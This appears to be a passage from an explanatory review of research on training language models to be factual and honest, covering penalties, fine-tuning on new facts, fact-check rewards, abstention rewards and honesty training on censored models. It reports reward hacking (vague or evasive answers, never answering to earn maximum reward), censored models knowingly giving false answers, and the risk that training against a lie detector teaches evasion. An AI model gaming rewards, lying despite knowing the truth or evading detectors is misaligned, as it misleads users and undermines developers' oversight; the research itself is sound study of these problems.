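Training with penalties alone worked almost as well as the full method on a single attempt. It also preserved the model's ability to find different solutions, which training with rewards alone reduced. This fits the worked example, where a demonstration lowers the probability of all the alternatives and a penalty lowers the probability of only one. But on two harder sets of competition problems, the copy trained only on correct attempts did slightly better on single attempts.

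The base model could already solve nearly all the problems in the table at least once in 256 attempts, so removing mistakes left plenty of correct solutions. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that training only on negative examples helps mainly where the model is already strong, and fails on unfamiliar tasks where standard reinforcement learning can succeed. For facts, penalties should help a model that sometimes names Canberra and sometimes Sydney as Australia's capital, but not one that has never encountered the answer.

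### True demonstrations can also cause errors

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that even training a model only on true answers can damage its knowledge of facts it already knew, if some of those answers are new to it. To test which facts Google's PaLM 2-S base model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of examples and sampled many answers. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different proportions of unknown facts.

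The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3k-8.3u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm.

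Training a model on new facts apparently causes errors because the new facts interfere with old facts about similar things, such as the location of Milan. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, some about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others about random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The facts about realistic names caused more errors as their number grew, but those about codes caused almost none, even with a million facts. A popular explanation was that such training teaches the model to make claims it has no basis for, in which case developers would need examples that teach it to hold back. But the model had no prior basis for either kind of fact, so both should have caused errors if that explanation were right.

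The remedy needed no examples of falsehood. Kaplan and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalizes the model when its predictions differ from those of an earlier copy of itself. With ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the model's accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. With the extra term, it fell by about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers also preserved old knowledge, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

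### Preference pairs and rewards from automatic fact-checks

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, made preference pairs for truthfulness without human labels. They sampled several biographies of the same person from a model, had another model split each one into separate claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia automatically. In each pair, they preferred the biography with the larger share of supported claims, and they trained the model on these pairs with DPO. In a second version, they used no outside source and scored each biography by how consistently a model answered questions about its claims.

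They tested Llama 2 on people who weren't in the training set. The table gives the average number of claims per biography.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| DPO, pairs checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| DPO, pairs scored by the model's consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 |

Both kinds of pairs removed more than half of the errors, but only the Wikipedia checks also increased the number of correct claims. The consistency scores were less reliable on medical questions, where they slightly increased the number of incorrect claims from Llama 1. The gains may not extend beyond the kind of question used in training. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama 3 on pairs of biographies with several preference methods, and nearly all of them improved biographies but did poorly on other kinds of question.

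Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared several training signals on Qwen3-8B in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. For supervised fine-tuning, they used the most accurate of eight responses to each prompt. For DPO, they used the two responses that differed most in accuracy, as long as their lengths were similar. They also tried reinforcement learning with three rewards: a general quality score from another model, the share of claims that web pages supported, and a reward of 1 if the pages contradicted nothing in the response and 0 otherwise.

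| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Incorrect short answers | Average on ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| General quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations hardly helped, DPO on preference pairs helped somewhat, and reinforcement learning with rewards based on fact-checks helped much more. But these methods differ in more than their use of negative examples. The first two used responses collected before training, while reinforcement learning used new responses, fact-checked as the model changed. Some of the good demonstrations were also partly false, because even the best of eight responses often contained errors.

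The all-or-nothing reward worked mainly by teaching the model which claims to leave out. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When Chen and colleagues required it to answer every question in a short-answer test, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not learned new facts.

The model could also exploit each reward. When the reward was the share of supported claims, the model could score well by writing vague statements or adding true but irrelevant ones, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward gives 1 for "I don't know" as well as for a correct answer, so a model could earn the maximum by never answering. A separate penalty for moving away from the original model discourages this, but when that penalty was too weak, the model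 wrote very short, uninformative responses.

### Training a model to abstain

Demonstrations of correct answers don't show a model what to do when it doesn't know the answer. To teach this, developers can find questions the model can't answer and use "I don't know" as the demonstration. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was correct.

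They compared this with a binary reward, which gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and a three-level reward, which differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know". The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four question-answering tests, where the model had no access to documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
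| Correct answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Correct answers and "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training only on correct answers made the model give more wrong ones, because it stopped abstaining. The binary reward had the same effect, although it penalized every wrong answer. Negative examples therefore didn't help with abstention when the training treated "I don't know" as being as bad as a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) also reports that right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy but eliminated abstention.

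The "I don't know" labels reduced errors but also greatly reduced correct answers. With a Qwen model, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3% and correct ones from 22.7% to 9.8%. With the three-level reward, Qwen gave a similar share of wrong answers, 12.9%, but nearly twice as many correct ones, 18.6%.

The three-level reward works because training compares each reply with others to the same question. Suppose three of the model's four replies are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". Under the binary reward, all four score −1, so training can't favor any of them. Under the three-level reward, the average is −0.75, so abstaining scores 0.75 above average and each wrong answer scores 0.25 below.

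If three replies are correct and one is "I don't know", the average score is 0.75, so abstaining now scores below average. In general, training encourages abstention exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, and a larger penalty for wrong answers would raise the threshold.

This reward can only strengthen replies that the model already gives sometimes. Chen and colleagues note that their model could express uncertainty from the start because it had already been post-trained. A base model might first need demonstrations of "I don't know", which are positive examples and contain no falsehoods.

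### Honesty about things the model knows

Abstention training deals with gaps in a model's knowledge. A model can also give a false answer despite having the relevant knowledge, which is hard to study without first training a model to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead uses existing Chinese models that developers had trained to avoid politically sensitive topics. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers to questions about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs but sometimes gave true ones, so they had at least some of the relevant knowledge.

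The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate questions on such topics, kept 90 that drew especially inaccurate answers from the larger Qwen model, and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. They then asked the censored models to judge the accuracy of their own earlier answers. When the prompt attributed an answer to another model, the censored models did almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, so they could recognize many of the falsehoods they produced. Asking a model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate worked less well, and the smaller Qwen model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

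They also fine-tuned the models on honesty data unrelated to China. In some examples, the model answered honestly despite a prompt that encouraged deception. In others, the model admitted that it had deceived the user earlier in the conversation. Training raised the probability only of the honest replies. The confession examples still contained labelled falsehoods, since each confession identified an earlier reply as deceptive, but training never directly penalized that reply.

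This honesty training transferred to the censored topics. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts before the training and 73% after it. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. But honesty may not explain the whole improvement, since fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, perhaps because any further training weakens censorship. Honesty data worked better than chat data, but no method removed all the false answers.

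In 2026, researchers used matched sets of true and false examples to test whether training on falsehoods would have the opposite effect. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer bloggers' gender from 400 posts and to argue for one answer, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on its correct arguments and another on its incorrect ones. For a closer match, they also trained one copy on 284 correct arguments and another on the same arguments with only the final answer reversed.

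The researchers then gave these models the questions about China, among other tests. All four copies repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model did. As with the chat data, further training had an effect, but it made no visible difference whether the training answers were true or false. The results were similar with Google's Gemma 3 27B.

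The model may not have recognized its wrong answers as wrong, in which case it learned to make mistakes rather than to lie. To test this, the researchers selected 34 persuasive but false answers. A probe found the correct gender in the model's activations for 74% of them. Training on these answers made the model repeat the government's framing more often. But the set was small, and the effect was weak and didn't extend to Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure.

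These experiments suggest that labelling statements true or false isn't enough to teach honesty. The confessions and honest replies dealt directly with the difference between what a model says and what it knows, and training on them transferred to a very different subject. The model may treat a wrong guess about a blogger's gender as an ordinary factual error. Developers could also penalize any reply that a lie detector flags, but this might teach the model to evade the detector rather than to stop lying.

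### The cost of labels and the effect of wrong ones

Human fact-checking is slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues report that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes for each model-written biography, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000, or $4 each. Reinforcement learning may need many new answers checked for every question in every round, so experts are most useful for building small test sets and checking whether cheaper labels are accurate. In Tian and colleagues' study, human checkers rated the accuracy of Llama 1's biographies at 58% before training on the Wikipedia-checked pairs and 85% after it, so it is unlikely that the model had only learned to exploit the automatic checker.

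Programs can check mathematics with very little computation because each problem has a known answer. For other subjects, an automatic checker needs reliable documents and a model to compare them with the answer. Chen and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance and had a 32-billion-parameter model compare the whole response with relevant passages. This method handled two to four times as many responses as checking every claim separately, but still required four copies of the checking model on a cluster of eight high-end processors.

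Automatic checks can also miss false claims. The all-or-nothing reward penalizes only contradictions, so a false claim receives no penalty if the saved pages don't discuss it. This is most likely for obscure details, which models also tend to get wrong. Chen and colleagues left out prompts with fewer than three relevant pages, which reduces the problem but leaves fewer obscure subjects in training.

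A model can supply labels without documents, but it may reward something other than accuracy. In the comparison on Qwen3-8B, training on general quality scores made long answers less accurate. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one response, its score rose by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The judging model's scores depended more on detail than on accuracy, so the training encouraged detail.

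Casademunt and colleagues suggest that good lie detectors could one day remove the need for known correct answers in honesty training. This is plausible for falsehoods that a model recognizes, because their censored models could judge their own answers. The detectors would still miss a myth that the model treats as true.

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but reverses a random 10% of its verdicts. A right answer then averages 0.8 and a wrong one −0.8, so training still pushes in the correct direction, but more weakly, and more labels can make up for the weaker signal. If the checker instead always accepts a particular myth, the myth scores 1 every time, and more labels only train the model more strongly to repeat it.

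With preference pairs, a consistent error can be less harmful than a random one. Tian and colleagues tried both a simple word comparison and GPT-3.5 to decide whether two sampled answers meant the same thing. The word comparison gave more accurate models in all four tests. The researchers suspect that it made the same kind of error throughout, while GPT-3.5 erred in both directions. DPO uses only the ranking of the biographies, which stays correct if a checker scores every one a little too low.

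Some models have improved even when the rewards were very noisy. *Mirage or Method?* finds that this happens mainly on tasks the model could already do well, and cites other work that attributes the gains to test questions that leaked into Qwen's training data. So an improvement after training doesn't prove the labels were correct. A developer can check whether the labels mattered by training a second copy on the same examples with the labels shuffled.
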